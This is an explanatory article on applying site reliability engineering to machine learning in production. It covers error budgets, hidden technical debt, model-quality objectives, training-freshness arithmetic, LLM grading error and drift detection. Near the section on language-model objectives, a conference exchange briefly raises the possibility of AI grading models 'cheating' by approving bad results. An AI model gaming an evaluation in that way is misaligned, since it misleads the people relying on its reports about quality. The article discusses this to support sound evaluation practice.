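# Applying Site Reliability Engineering to Machine Learning in Production

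## Why machine learning needed a different reliability practice

Site reliability engineering (SRE) means running software services with engineering methods and explicit, measured reliability targets. It began at Google in 2003, when the company put a software engineer in charge of a "Production Team" of seven. In the *Introduction* to Google's SRE book, that engineer describes SRE as what happens "when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team".

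Companies had traditionally had developers write software and system administrators keep it running. Developers wanted to launch features, but most outages follow a change, and administrators wanted nothing to break while they were on call. Administrators introduced launch reviews, and developers got around them by relabeling launches as "incremental updates". Google staffed its operations teams with people who could program, capped their manual work at half their time so that they could spend the rest on automation, and set a number that both groups would use to settle disputes over releases.

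### Targets and error budgets

That number comes from two others. A service level indicator (SLI) is a measurement of how well a service is working; the form that Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends is the number of good events divided by the number of all events. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator over a stated period. The error budget is the amount of failure the objective permits:

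error budget = (1 − SLO) × number of events

Suppose a payment service receives 10 million requests in four weeks, and its objective is that 99.9% of them succeed. The error budget is 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 failed requests. An outage that fails 4,000 requests uses 40% of it.

The team decides in advance what it will do when the budget runs out. Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a team that has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs, until the service is back within its objective. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget (2,000 failed requests in the example), the team must carry out a postmortem, an investigation of what went wrong and how to prevent it. While budget remains, developers may use it for risky launches. Google's *Embracing Risk*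 describes this as a control loop on release speed, in which developers who see the budget running low ask for more tests themselves because running out would stall their own work.

A reliability target of 100% would be counterproductive. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable, and a team that is allowed no failures cannot change anything, because any change could cause one.

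All of this depends on what counts as a good event. For a web service, the usual test is whether the server responded quickly enough and without an error code. Todd Underwood, who founded Google's SRE teams for machine learning, called this test "delightfully simplistic" in a 2021 interview on the reliability podcast Resilience in Action. He said it was adequate for some services and useless for the rest.

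### What happens inside a machine learning system

A machine learning model is a data structure that software builds from examples, for tasks too hard to program by hand. In the conference talk *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) divided the system around a model into five stages. A fraud model at a payment company illustrates what each stage does.

Data ingestion reads records of past payments, including the amount, the merchant, the customer's history and whether the customer later disputed the charge. Preprocessing cleans those records and turns them into features, the facts about each payment that are relevant to the prediction. Each example also needs a ground-truth label, the correct answer, which here is whether the payment was fraudulent. Training uses the labelled examples to create a model or update the existing one. The quality check then tests the new model's predictions offline, before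 they affect any customer. Serving loads the model and returns a prediction for each new payment while the customer waits. Other software schedules these five stages and tracks which data produced each model.

If the model goes wrong and marks every payment as fraud, the servers still answer all 10 million requests on time, with well-formed responses. The indicator stays at 100% and the error budget is untouched, but no shop can sell anything. Underwood used this case in 2025 on Google Prodcast's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*, where he and his host agreed that such a service "might as well be down".

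A model can also fail when no program has crashed and nobody has changed its design. In the 2021 interview, Underwood imagined a fraud model that draws on five sources of data. An infrastructure fault truncates two of them, the transaction outcomes and the customers' fraud history. Training still finishes normally and produces a valid, recent file of about the right size, but the model built from it finds no fraud.

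Delays in training also do damage that uptime does not measure. After an eight-hour outage, a web server can simply resume service, but a training pipeline has eight hours of unread data to process. Underwood estimates that catching up may take anything from 16 to 200 hours, depending on how much spare capacity the team has bought. If training falls behind between two and four every afternoon because traffic peaks then, and the company is slow to recognise new kinds of fraud as a result, fraudsters will launch their new schemes during those hours. Adding machines does not always solve this. When many machines update one model at once, each works from a slightly outdated copy and corrects errors that another has already corrected, so the model's values can swing back and forth around the right answer without settling.

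### The debt outside the learning code

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google had already described where such faults come from in their 2015 paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They borrowed the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor of technical debt, meaning the future maintenance cost that a team takes on when it moves quickly now. They argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus a set of their own that arise in the connections between parts and are not fixed by tidying up the code.

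The best-known figure in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* shows the learning code as a small black box among much larger boxes for the rest of the system. According to the paper, a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. The paper gives no measurements to support those percentages. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,928 open-source Python projects that depend on common machine learning libraries and found that traditional source code still makes up most of such systems. This supports the claim that machine learning code is the smaller part, but does not confirm the 5% figure.

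Entanglement is the most basic of the mechanisms. A model combines all its inputs, so changing one can alter the weights of all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to training settings, sampling methods and the choice of data. Even improving one model can make the whole system less accurate. Suppose three fraud models decide by majority vote on 100 payments. The first is wrong on payments 1 to 10, the second on 11 to 20 and the third on 21 to 30. No two are wrong on the same payment, so the vote is always right. Replacing the first model with one that is wrong only on payments 11 to 15 halves that model's errors, but they now coincide with the second model's, so the vote is wrong on those five payments.

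Data dependencies cause related problems. A compiler can list the code a program relies on, but few comparable tools exist for the data a model relies on. Some inputs are unstable because another team owns them and may change them at any time. Suppose a supplier's risk score has always run too high, and a fraud model has learned to discount it. If the supplier corrects the score, the model will keep discounting it and miss fraud. A team can protect itself by freezing a version of the input, but that version will go stale, and the team will have several versions to maintain.

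Other inputs add little to a model's accuracy but can still cause failures. The paper's example is a company that moves to a new product numbering scheme and leaves both old and new numbers in the model. New products have only a new number, but the model still relies on the old number for some of the old products. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and predictions for those products fail. Teams can find such features by retraining the model without each one in turn and checking whether performance gets worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend doing this regularly, since a feature that was useful at first may have since become redundant.

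Other teams can also come to depend on a model's predictions, which often end up in logs or shared files where any team can use them without telling anyone. For example, a marketing group might read fraud scores from a log to decide who receives a discount. When the fraud team retrains its model, the scores shift and the discounts go to different people. The fraud team doesn't know it caused this because it doesn't know that the marketing group, an "undeclared consumer" in the paper's terms, uses its scores. Access controls prevent this problem, but without them, engineers with a deadline will use whatever signal is easiest to get.

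A model can directly shape its own future training data. When a fraud model blocks a payment, for example, the data never shows whether that payment was honest. Researchers know how to study this kind of loop, and a team can weaken it by making some decisions at random. Hidden feedback loops connect systems through the outside world, with no data passing between them. Suppose one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them. When the first improves, visitors click differently, and the second begins learning from the changed clicks. The two systems can even belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues describe two investment firms whose market-prediction models react to each other's trades, so a bug in one can affect the other.

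Configuration is the last of the mechanisms. It covers which features the model uses, which dates the data come from, and dozens of settings for training. In a mature system, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of conventional code, yet engineers often treat them as an afterthought. The paper lists the kind of facts that somebody has to remember: one feature was logged wrongly from 14 to 17 September, another has no data before 7 October, and a third is not available in production, so live requests must use substitutes for it. Anyone who extends the training period by a month without knowing these facts will train a faulty model and see no error message. The remedy is to treat configuration as code, with full review, automatic checks of basic facts, and an easy way to see how two models' settings differ.

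The paper bases these claims on its authors' experience at Google. It reports no failure rates, does not rank the mechanisms by how often they cause harm, and acknowledges that technical debt provides no strict metric that a team could track over time. It gives a dollar figure for only one loss. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code, and the paper cites this as a warning about old code paths in general.

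Later researchers have tried to measure the debt by counting code comments in which programmers admit to it. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, used a classifier to find such comments, including those that describe temporary workarounds, in 477 software projects. They made up 4.10% of all comments in machine learning projects, 3.95% in projects built around large language models and 3.23% in other software. The rate in machine learning projects was thus 1.27 times that in other software, whereas an earlier study had found it to be twice as high. These figures are rough. When the researchers read 377 of the flagged comments from the language-model projects, they judged 44% to be false positives. The method also measures something narrower than the debt the 2015 paper describes, because programmers can admit only to shortcuts they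 know about, so it misses problems such as undeclared consumers.

### From one ads model to a general practice

Google had been running machine learning under SRE well before the 2015 paper. Underwood joined the company in 2009 and has joked that he was "duped into founding" the SRE team for its advertising models "without knowing what ML or SRE were". Advertising was a natural place to begin because a bad model reduced revenue. Google could charge only when a user clicked, so a badly chosen advertisement earned nothing, but it still cost money to find and display, and it annoyed the user.

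Underwood's 2021 talk describes how one team's model grows into a shared platform. The model succeeds, and the team keeps retraining and redeploying it until it has a system. Other teams notice and want the same for their models. Soon dozens of teams have hundreds of models on the system, each slightly different. In the interview from the same year, he described 12 or 13 reliability engineers looking after thousands of models that belonged to hundreds of teams. Engineers responsible for that many models cannot know what each one is for, let alone whether its answers are good. A model's developers do know, but once the model is stable, its quality often drops because of stalled pipelines or serving settings that they do not control. Underwood listed who should handle quality problems as an unsolved question.

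He also called the platform "(Almost) Just another distributed system", in need of the usual capacity planning, monitoring and incident response. His colleague McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying Machine Learning in Production*, likewise reported that the common failures of a large machine learning platform tend to be the ones that occur in other large systems. The case for a separate practice is that these ordinary faults can be harder to notice in machine learning. The truncated data in the fraud example produce a worse model that is still served on time, whereas a fault like that in a conventional service will often cause errors that someone can count.

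Underwood had for years been publicly sceptical that machine learning mattered much to reliability engineers. In *SRE and ML*, Underwood (2022) announced a change of mind because many organisations now used machine learning systems, businesses were starting to run on them, and they touched sensitive areas of policy. Underwood calls model quality the only true end-to-end indicator for such a system, and says engineers had avoided model quality because organisations seldom define it systematically or monitor it continuously, judging it takes a subject expert, and SREs dislike being responsible for numbers they cannot control.

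*Reliable Machine Learning* (2022) came out that September. Underwood wrote it with Cathy Chen, Niall Richard Murphy, Kranti Parisa and D. Sculley, the lead author of the 2015 paper. The 408-page book is written for data scientists, product managers and business owners as well as reliability engineers. Google's advertising teams are well represented among the five authors. Murphy had managed the ads machine learning teams in Google's Dublin office, according to the author notes reproduced by the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, and later headed SRE for Microsoft's Azure cloud.

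Chen, Sculley and colleagues (2022) wrote their book because they thought the state of the industry was "very poor". In the abstract of one chapter, *Data Management Principles*, they complain that no framework for running machine learning in production exists and that most people are "just making it up as they go along". SRE was the nearest framework available, though they say it is not the whole story. The publisher's contents list supports this, with chapters on data management, fairness and privacy, and fitting machine learning into an organisation, as well as on training, serving, monitoring and incident response. The section headings on training read like rules of thumb: "Most Failures Will Not Be ML Failures", "Good Models Will Become Bad", "Data Will Be Unavailable".

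The headings deliberately avoid naming tools. On the 2025 podcast Underwood, by then head of reliability at the AI company Anthropic, recalled that he and his co-authors wanted the book to last longer than technical books usually do, so they wrote about principles, such as how to think about managing data or troubleshooting an incident. The difficulty was being concrete enough to help a reader without being "useless in two weeks". He called the book's reception "super steady" and was surprised that people had mentioned it to him about as often in the past month as in the same month a year earlier. That is one author's impression of how much attention the book gets, and is little evidence of whether teams that follow it run more reliable systems. Asked what he would write now, he described a different book, about directing production work that computers carry out.

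## Setting objectives for model quality

Before a team can set an error budget for a model, it has to decide which of the model's outputs count as errors. It can then follow much the same procedure that Google teaches for ordinary services: choose indicators, set a target for each, and agree in advance what to do if the model misses a target.

### From a task to a set of targets

The team starts by identifying who uses the predictions and what they need. Shops that rely on the fraud model need honest payments to go through and fraudulent ones to be blocked, and the percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure of this. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that approves everything is right 99% of the time and would meet a 95% objective without stopping any fraud. Setting separate limits on missed fraud and blocked honest payments avoids this problem. Even then, measuring a service's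 reliability only approximates what the user needs, as Crous, Roth and Hurd point out in *Product-Focused Reliability for SRE*.

Google also separates the outcome that matters to users from the method of measuring it. A fraud decision could count as "correct" if no customer disputed it within 60 days, or if a human reviewer agreed with it. Disputes come late and never arise for blocked payments. Reviewers are quicker, but they cost money and make mistakes.

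For the indicators, Underwood's 2021 talk lists events that should count as violations, under the heading "Measure what you would respond to". The table groups these events by stage and adds illustrative objectives for the fraud model.

| Stage | Violations listed by Underwood | Illustrative objective |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Incomplete, too big, too small, or differently distributed on some slice | 99% of hourly batches contain at least 98% of the expected records |
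| Training | Too slow, stuck, or using far more resources | 99% of predictions come from a model trained on data less than six hours old |
| Serving | Model will not load, or responds much more slowly | 99.9% of requests get a valid score within 100 milliseconds |
| Quality | Significant change | At most 10% of fraud gets through, and at most 0.5% of honest payments are blocked |

*Building Long Term Reliability in Machine learning Models via Service level objectives* (Barman, 2024) builds on the same list and suggests calibration as a quality objective. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the payments it scores at 10% turn out to be fraudulent. Calibration is not enough by itself. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that scores every payment at 1% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

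Uber's *Model Excellence Scores* describes a company-wide version of this procedure. Uber tracks data quality, freshness, drift and accuracy on live traffic, among other things, and combines the results into a pass or fail for each use of machine learning. Every indicator must come with steps for improving it, and every agreement has a named owner. Because one model's output may be another's input, Uber also notifies the owners of related models when something misses its target. The company reports a 60% improvement in the overall prediction performance of its models, but doesn't say how it calculated the figure. The framework also led Uber to start retuning all its models automatically, so the measurements alone may not account for the gain.

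Teams usually base their first target on current performance. In Google's example, a service that succeeded on 97.123% of requests over four weeks gets an initial objective of 97%. tianpan.co's *SLOs for Non-Deterministic Systems* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, gives the same advice for language models and calls a 95% objective "aspirational fiction" for a system that answers 82% of questions correctly. Google suggests tracking the higher figure as an aspirational objective, which triggers no action when the team misses it. But a low baseline can also mean that the model isn't ready. If users need 95% of answers to be correct, a model that meets an 82% objective still isn't good enough. Google wants product managers to agree that the objective is good enough for users, developers to agree to reduce risk when the error budget runs out, and the production team to agree that it can defend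 the objective without exhausting itself.

What users will accept also varies. On Google Prodcast in 2025, Underwood said most users of AI services would give up one and a half or two "nines" of reliability (for example, going from 99.99% to 99%) for twice the capacity.

### Earning production objectives

A new model has no record on which to base targets, and its developers want to change it often. In 2021, Underwood proposed letting model owners train, evaluate and serve models without outside approval and with minimal objectives. Once a model met certain conditions, which Underwood summarised as "Basically that it works," its owners could request "promotion" and receive production objectives. The aim was to give new teams flexibility at the start and then a quick route to reliable training, automatic capacity and incident response from SREs.

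He also suggested a way to automate the decision. For a regularly retrained model, predicted reliability would be the average over its last n runs. For any other model, the prediction would come from models with similar structure and features, adjusted for the differences. He called that part future work. The average is a poor estimate when n is small. For example, a model whose training fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of 20 successful runs in a row.

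### Quality as the end-to-end indicator

Of the indicators in the table, Underwood considers quality the only true end-to-end one. He argued in 2022 that if quality is good, everything must be working well enough, and that if a good model turns bad, something has gone wrong. Someone may have changed the model's definition, trained it on broken data, or left it alone while the world changed. TWIML's *Model Quality as a Reliability Problem*, the abstract of another of his talks, adds that changes in quality reliably identify subtle problems in feature storage, metadata, configuration, training and serving.

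Underwood (2024), in *Do Re MI for Training Metrics*, defended the claim with two cases. A training system that stays up and processes all its data but produces a useless model has achieved nothing. If a system crashed constantly and still produced an impressive model, that would be a mystery, but "it certainly wouldn't be a failure".

The converse, that good quality shows everything works, is the weaker half of the argument. It holds only if the measurement covers everything users care about, a condition Underwood attaches himself. Suppose a fault makes the fraud service drop a tenth of its requests. The scores it still returns may be as accurate as before, in which case measured quality stays high unless the team counts each missing score as an error. An overall average can hide a collapse in quality in one small country. A stalled training pipeline may do no visible harm until fraudsters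 change their methods, by which time the team has a backlog to clear. A team that accepts Underwood's claim therefore still needs the other rows of the table.

Underwood accepts that quality is often badly defined and largely outside SREs' control. In the 2021 Resilience in Action interview *Oversize Coffee Mugs, SLOs, and ML with Todd Underwood*, he described how Google was handling this at the time. SREs checked that processes were running, that data arrived at the expected rate in roughly the expected format, and that training produced a valid model file. Model owners chose quality metrics for their own tasks. The owner of a search model, for instance, could check whether people clicked on any of the ten results. Google had no test that went beyond the SREs' checks and still worked for any model, and Underwood said this was "not a problem we've solved". He advised owners to think early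 about five to ten metrics that would show whether their model was working.

The objection about control is only partly right, because engineers who run the infrastructure can prevent many of the systems errors that ruin models, even if they cannot design a better model. In 2024 Underwood listed ordinary examples, such as reading a directory full of the wrong files, running yesterday's configuration on today's model, or using hardware that silently corrupts data. He thought such errors harmed quality about as often as bad data and bad model designs did, but gave no counts.

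### Faster measurements for training

Speed is a harder problem. Underwood was working on training systems at OpenAI when he gave the 2024 talk, and he conceded there that quality is hard to measure, imprecise and too slow, and that it doesn't identify a cause. Someone who learns at the end of the day that a model has got worse knows only that something went wrong somewhere. He proposed three proxy metrics for training:

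- Training uptime = time making progress ÷ all time
- Throughput = processor cycles spent training the model ÷ all cycles available
- Machine health = reliable, trustworthy machines ÷ all machines paid for

A training run makes progress when it reads data and produces a model that can do something it couldn't do before. If a team stops a run and restarts it from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) that is six hours old, when it could have used one from 30 minutes ago, the machines repeat five and a half hours of work. Underwood subtracts those hours from uptime, even though the machines were busy.

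A common measure of throughput is the number of tokens, or text fragments, that the system processes per second, divided by the theoretical maximum. Underwood warned that nobody reaches even 70%. A team at 1% should fix its software before buying more processors. Its machines may be waiting for data or for each other, or saving checkpoints too often. If they save checkpoints too rarely, though, each crash destroys more work.

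Machine health matters because rare faults become routine in large systems. A session by NVIDIA engineers in USENIX's *SREcon26 Americas Conference Program* (2026) describes how a 0.01% failure rate guarantees failures every day at more than 10,000 processors. A crashed machine is easy to find, but one that corrupts data may go unnoticed until the model turns out to be wrong.

These ratios are quicker to measure than quality, and a low one shows engineers where to look for problems. But Underwood says that if a model proves worse on Wednesday than it was on Monday, the two days between were not uptime. The team can discover this only by measuring quality. TrainCheck, an open-source tool that Yuxuan Jiang and Ryan Huang of the University of Michigan presented at the same 2026 conference, tries to detect some of these problems. It checks rules about what should happen inside training, such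 as whether each update step changes the model's parameters. This can expose a run that is consuming data without learning, but a run can pass every check and still train on the wrong files.

### A worked quality budget

In a hypothetical example, a model routes 2,000,000 customer messages in 28 days, with an objective of sending 95% to the right department. Its error budget is 5% of 2,000,000, or 100,000 errors. The model is wrong 4% of the time even when nothing is broken, so normal operation uses 80,000 of these errors and leaves 20,000 for faults.

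Suppose a fault raises the error rate from its normal 4% to 9%. At about 71,400 decisions a day, that adds about 3,570 errors a day, which would use up the spare allowance of 20,000 errors in about 5.6 days. Cutting the normal error rate to 3% would double the spare allowance, so improving normal accuracy also gives more time to deal with faults.

Alert settings from a web service would not suit the routing model. The burn rate is the observed error rate divided by the rate that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the period. For the routing model, it is 0.8 in normal operation, 1.8 during the fault, and 20 if every decision is wrong. A complete outage of a web service with a 99.9% objective has a burn rate of 1,000.

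All this assumes that the team knows which decisions were wrong. In practice it may check only a random sample, and the error rate in a sample varies by chance. With a true error rate p and n labels, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,000 labels a day and an error rate of 4%, it is about 0.62 percentage points, so a rise from 4% to 5% is about 1.6 standard errors. If the team raised an alarm every time a day's sample reached 5%, it would get one or two false alarms every 28 days while the true rate stayed at 4%, and it would miss about half the days on which the true rate was 5%.

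With 10,000 labels a day, the same rise is about 5 standard errors and hard to mistake for chance. The team can instead keep labeling 1,000 a day and wait a week, which makes the rise about 4.3 standard errors but delays detection by several days. The jump to 9% is 8 standard errors even with 1,000 labels, so the team can detect it without more labels or a longer wait.

Bigger samples cannot solve the problem of late labels. If labels take two weeks to arrive, as they might when customers have to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge, the fault uses up the spare budget more than a week before the team sees the first evidence.

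### Freshness and catching up

Teams can measure freshness immediately, since it requires only the age of the data behind each prediction. Some pipelines, such as a billing run that must finish before the month closes, need a deadline. A fraud model needs enough throughput to keep up with new payments and recover after an outage.

Suppose training stops for D hours and then resumes at c times the rate at which new data arrive. It starts with D hours of backlog. In each hour it processes c hours' worth of data while one more hour's worth arrives, so the backlog shrinks by c − 1. Catching up takes

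D ÷ (c − 1) hours.

After an eight-hour outage with c = 1.25, the pipeline catches up 8 ÷ 0.25 = 32 hours after it restarts. Underwood's estimates of 16 to 200 hours for the same outage correspond to c = 1.5 and c = 1.04. In the 2021 interview, he described teams that turned down SRE support because they could tolerate a four-hour outage. He would ask whether they could tolerate 24 hours, or a week. With c = 1.25, the model isn't up to date again until 20 hours after the start of a four-hour outage.

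A team can use this arithmetic to work out how much spare capacity its objective requires. The illustrative target in the table is that 99% of predictions come from a model trained on data less than six hours old. With steady traffic, this allows about 6.7 hours of staler predictions in a 28-day period (672 hours). During an eight-hour outage, the data pass the six-hour limit two hours before the restart. With c = 1.25, they stay over the limit for another eight hours after the restart, so a single outage leads to ten hours of stale predictions and the team misses its objective. With c = 1.5, they stay over it for only four more hours, and the total of six hours is within the 6.7 allowed.

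### When the repair is a new model

Release freezes make sense for conventional services because changes cause most outages. But a model can also fail because conditions have changed since it was trained. It then needs newer data, and a policy that halts every release would block the fix. Uber lists retraining with fresh data among the actions to take when freshness or drift misses its target.

Retraining can also reproduce the problem if the training data is damaged. If half the fraud records are missing, a model retrained on the rest will be no better, so the team should stop retraining until it has repaired the data. Uber's list therefore includes checking the pipelines that supply the features.

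A sensible policy would therefore distinguish between kinds of change when the budget runs out. The team could halt new features and model designs but continue routine retraining with the same code, as long as the data pass their checks and each new model passes its quality test. Google's guidance is consistent with this, since it describes a freeze as halting "certain changes". Some SREs question blanket freezes even for ordinary software. At the 2026 conference, Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan described how Netflix is replacing them with rules based on the risk of each service, and Daria Barteneva of Microsoft called "freeze all changes" a fragile equilibrium that teams fall into when they lack a shared way of making decisions. None of the three was discussing retraining, for which the case against a blanket freeze is stronger.

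### Objectives for language models

A large language model can answer the same question differently each time, and several of the answers may be acceptable. When an audience member asked in 2024 how to measure the reliability of a product built on one, Underwood suggested starting with whether users can connect and get a response. He also recommended letting people flag bad answers and, where the privacy policy allows it, having humans evaluate a sample of requests and responses.

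Some published objectives cover latency and availability but not correctness. In *Dashboards & Dragons*, Griffith and Furino (2025) presented examples from Bloomberg's AI platform. One requires the first token of a response to arrive within 500 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests over a rolling day. Another requires 99.9% of calls to return without a server error. They named correctness as a key issue but offered no objective for it, leaving its evaluation to other language models.

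In the talk *Observability for LLMs*, TikTok engineer Munaf (2026) gives an example in which the error rate is normal and responses are only slightly slower, but quality falls and complaints rise. Memory pressure on the processors has left room for fewer reference documents, and more answers are cut off before they finish. Even so, Munaf lists a falling quality score among the signals to watch for gradual regression, rather than among those that justify paging an engineer, such as queue times and memory use.

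According to TechTarget's *SREs map uncharted territory with LLMOps* (2025), Microsoft's Brendan Burns said the company relies on user feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, to tell whether Azure Copilot is working right. An outage anywhere in Microsoft's Azure cloud also lowers these ratings, because people are annoyed. A team that used ratings as its quality indicator would therefore count some of those outages against the model's error budget.

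Graded samples come closer to an ordinary objective. tianpan.co (2026) gives the example of requiring 95% of sampled responses to score at least 4.0 on a quality rubric over 28 days. It recommends running rule-based checks on all traffic and having a language model grade either 5–10% of responses or those flagged by simpler checks. However, only a random sample can support the budget, because flagged responses are likely to be worse than average. tianpan.co's *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* (2026) recommends a "gold cohort", a sample of live traffic drawn at a known rate and graded later. It describes sampling 1–10% of high-volume traffic as standard practice. At the routing model's volume, 1% is about 700 responses a day, which is too few to detect a one-point rise overnight, but 10%, about 7,000, is enough.

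The blog also proposes separate budgets for different failures, such as 5% for factual errors and 0.1% for safety violations. Small samples are almost useless for checking the safety budget. If the true violation rate were 0.2%, double the budget, a random sample of 1,000 responses would still contain no violations about 14% of the time.

The grader also makes errors. Splunk's *How to Set Up Evals with LLM-as-Judge* cites research from Notre Dame and Purdue in which off-the-shelf language models agreed with experts only 64–68% of the time on tasks that need expert knowledge. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, since experts also disagree with each other, but a disagreement rate of 32–36% is far larger than a 5% error budget. Even a much better grader can make a service that meets its 95% objective appear to miss it. Suppose 4% of responses are bad, and the grader catches 90% of those but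 also fails 5% of the good ones. The measured error rate will be 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 8.4%.

At the 2025 conference, an attendee asked Burns how to stop models from "cheating" by approving bad results. He replied that models have no motive to do so, which Niall Murphy disputed. Both thought the volume of testing made automated grading necessary, but wanted people to evaluate results at some stage before release. Human grades also let a team correct the measured rate. If people regrade one random sample of the responses the grading model passed and another of those it failed, the team can estimate how often the model is wrong in each direction and adjust the 8.4% back towards 4%. The team would need to repeat this whenever it changed the grading model or the rubric.

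## Detecting drift and silent degradation

A team can count an error against its quality budget only after learning that a prediction was wrong. In financial fraud, that often takes one to six months, according to *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*. During that time, a model can lose accuracy while its servers keep returning valid responses, which engineers call silent degradation. They therefore look for earlier signs in the model's inputs, its predictions and users' reactions.

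### Five problems in one fraud model

Here x is everything the fraud model receives about a payment, and y is the correct answer, fraudulent or honest. P(x) is how common each kind of payment is, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer for a payment with features x. Training gives the model an estimate of P(y|x) from past payments.

Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of a model's inputs. Suppose 50% of payments come from shops, 30% from a website and 20% from a phone app. If the app becomes more popular and its share rises to 30%, P(x) has changed. An app payment of a given kind may still be as likely to be fraudulent as before, and if so, what the model learned is still true. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), which here is the probability of fraud given a payment's features. For example, fraudsters might learn to copy customers' normal spending, so that kinds of payment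 that used to be safe are now often fraudulent.

The other three problems arise in the company's own systems. Training-serving skew means that the same payment produces a different x in training than in live use. The training code might measure the time since the customer's last payment in seconds, while the live code uses milliseconds. A stale model still estimates an old P(y|x), perhaps because retraining stopped six weeks ago, before a new scam began. With broken inputs, the recorded x is wrong, for example when the service that supplies customers' histories has failed and the model receives blanks or last month's values.

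*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) lists seven terms for such shifts and notes that their definitions often conflict. The distinctions matter because the repairs differ. New training data can correct for concept drift, but a unit error needs a code change.

### Checks on incoming data

The earliest warning can come from the team that supplies the data. Sculley and colleagues proposed that upstream producers should have service level objectives that take the model's needs into account, and that their alerts should reach the machine learning system. The customer-history service might promise to update 99% of records within an hour. When it misses that target, the fraud team can pause training before a new model learns from bad records. McGlohon adds that data owners need to know where and when a model uses their data. An upstream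 service can meet its objective even after its owners deliberately change a unit or the meaning of a field.

Schema checks run as soon as a record arrives. A schema lists the fields a record must contain and each field's type and allowed values. For instance, it could require a positive payment amount and allow at most 2% of payments to lack a customer history. Engineers interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) set up alerts of this kind, and one team notifies engineers whenever a production feed has missing data.

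These checks catch blanks, wrong types and impossible values within seconds or minutes, but they miss wrong values that look valid. The unit error above happened to a fraud model whose input changed from seconds to milliseconds, as Weichbrodt (2023) described in *Symptom-based alerting for machine learning*, a talk at the reliability conference SREcon. The new values were still positive numbers, so a schema would flag them only if someone had set an upper limit. Last month's customer history also passes these checks unless the record carries a date.

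Shankar and Parameswaran describe a mobile app with about 20 recommendation tasks, each using on the order of 10,000 features. The pipeline for user features had not run successfully for weeks, and the models kept reading old values, which worked badly for new users. The company discovered the failure when accuracy dropped. Missing values in those columns had been increasing, so a check on them could have caught the problem sooner. But thousands of such checks are hard to keep up to date. Shankar and Parameswaran report that teams spend months or years relaxing checks that reject good data and tightening others after failures.

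The team can check for training-serving skew more exactly. It logs the features that the live service computed for a sample of payments, runs the same payments through the training code and compares the results. Any difference needs an explanation, so no statistical test is necessary. The comparison misses errors that are in both the serving code and the training code.

### The population stability index

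Once enough records have arrived, a team can compare their distribution with the training data. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current customers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. They divide a feature's values into bins and compare each bin's share at training, p, with its share now, q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q ÷ p)

No term can be negative, because q − p and the logarithm always have the same sign. For the growth in app payments, the calculation is:

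| Channel | p | q | (q − p) ln(q ÷ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Website | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| App | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |

By the customary rule, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule to Lewis. Under it, the app's growth would cause no warning.

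Real features can cross these levels quickly. *CredWise* (2026) compared loans from 2017 and 2018 with its training data from 2007 to 2016. The index for the share of available credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018, while the index for annual income stayed below 0.01. *CredWise* notes that such figures do not establish that a model has got worse.

The index can stay at zero while a model fails. For example, 10,000 payments might include 5,000 from shops, 3,000 from the website and 2,000 from the app. Of the 100 fraudulent ones, 90 come through the app, 5 through the website and 5 through shops. A very simple model requires extra identification for every app payment and stops 90% of the fraud. Fraudsters then move to the website, which now has 90 fraudulent payments, while the app has 5. Over the same period, 85 honest payments move from the website to the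 app. Each channel's share of payments is unchanged, so the index is exactly 0, but the model now stops only 5% of the fraud.

Harmless drift can also produce a high index. If a holiday sale moved the three channels' shares from 50/30/20 to 20/30/50, the index would be 0.55, more than twice the threshold for a substantial change. But a model that is equally accurate in all three channels would not lose accuracy.

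### Sample size and false alarms

The customary levels also don't account for the number of records. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) builds on a correction by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who multiply the index by nm ÷ (n + m), where n and m are the numbers of records in the two samples. If nothing has changed, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where r is the number of bins. With three bins, it exceeds 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. With 100 payments in each sample, the 0.063 in the example becomes 3.1, which could easily be noise. With 10,000 in each, it becomes 314, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

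The mean of that distribution is r − 1. With ten bins, 100 new payments and a very large reference sample, the index therefore averages about 9 ÷ 100, or 0.09, when nothing has changed. With 50 new payments, it averages about 0.18.

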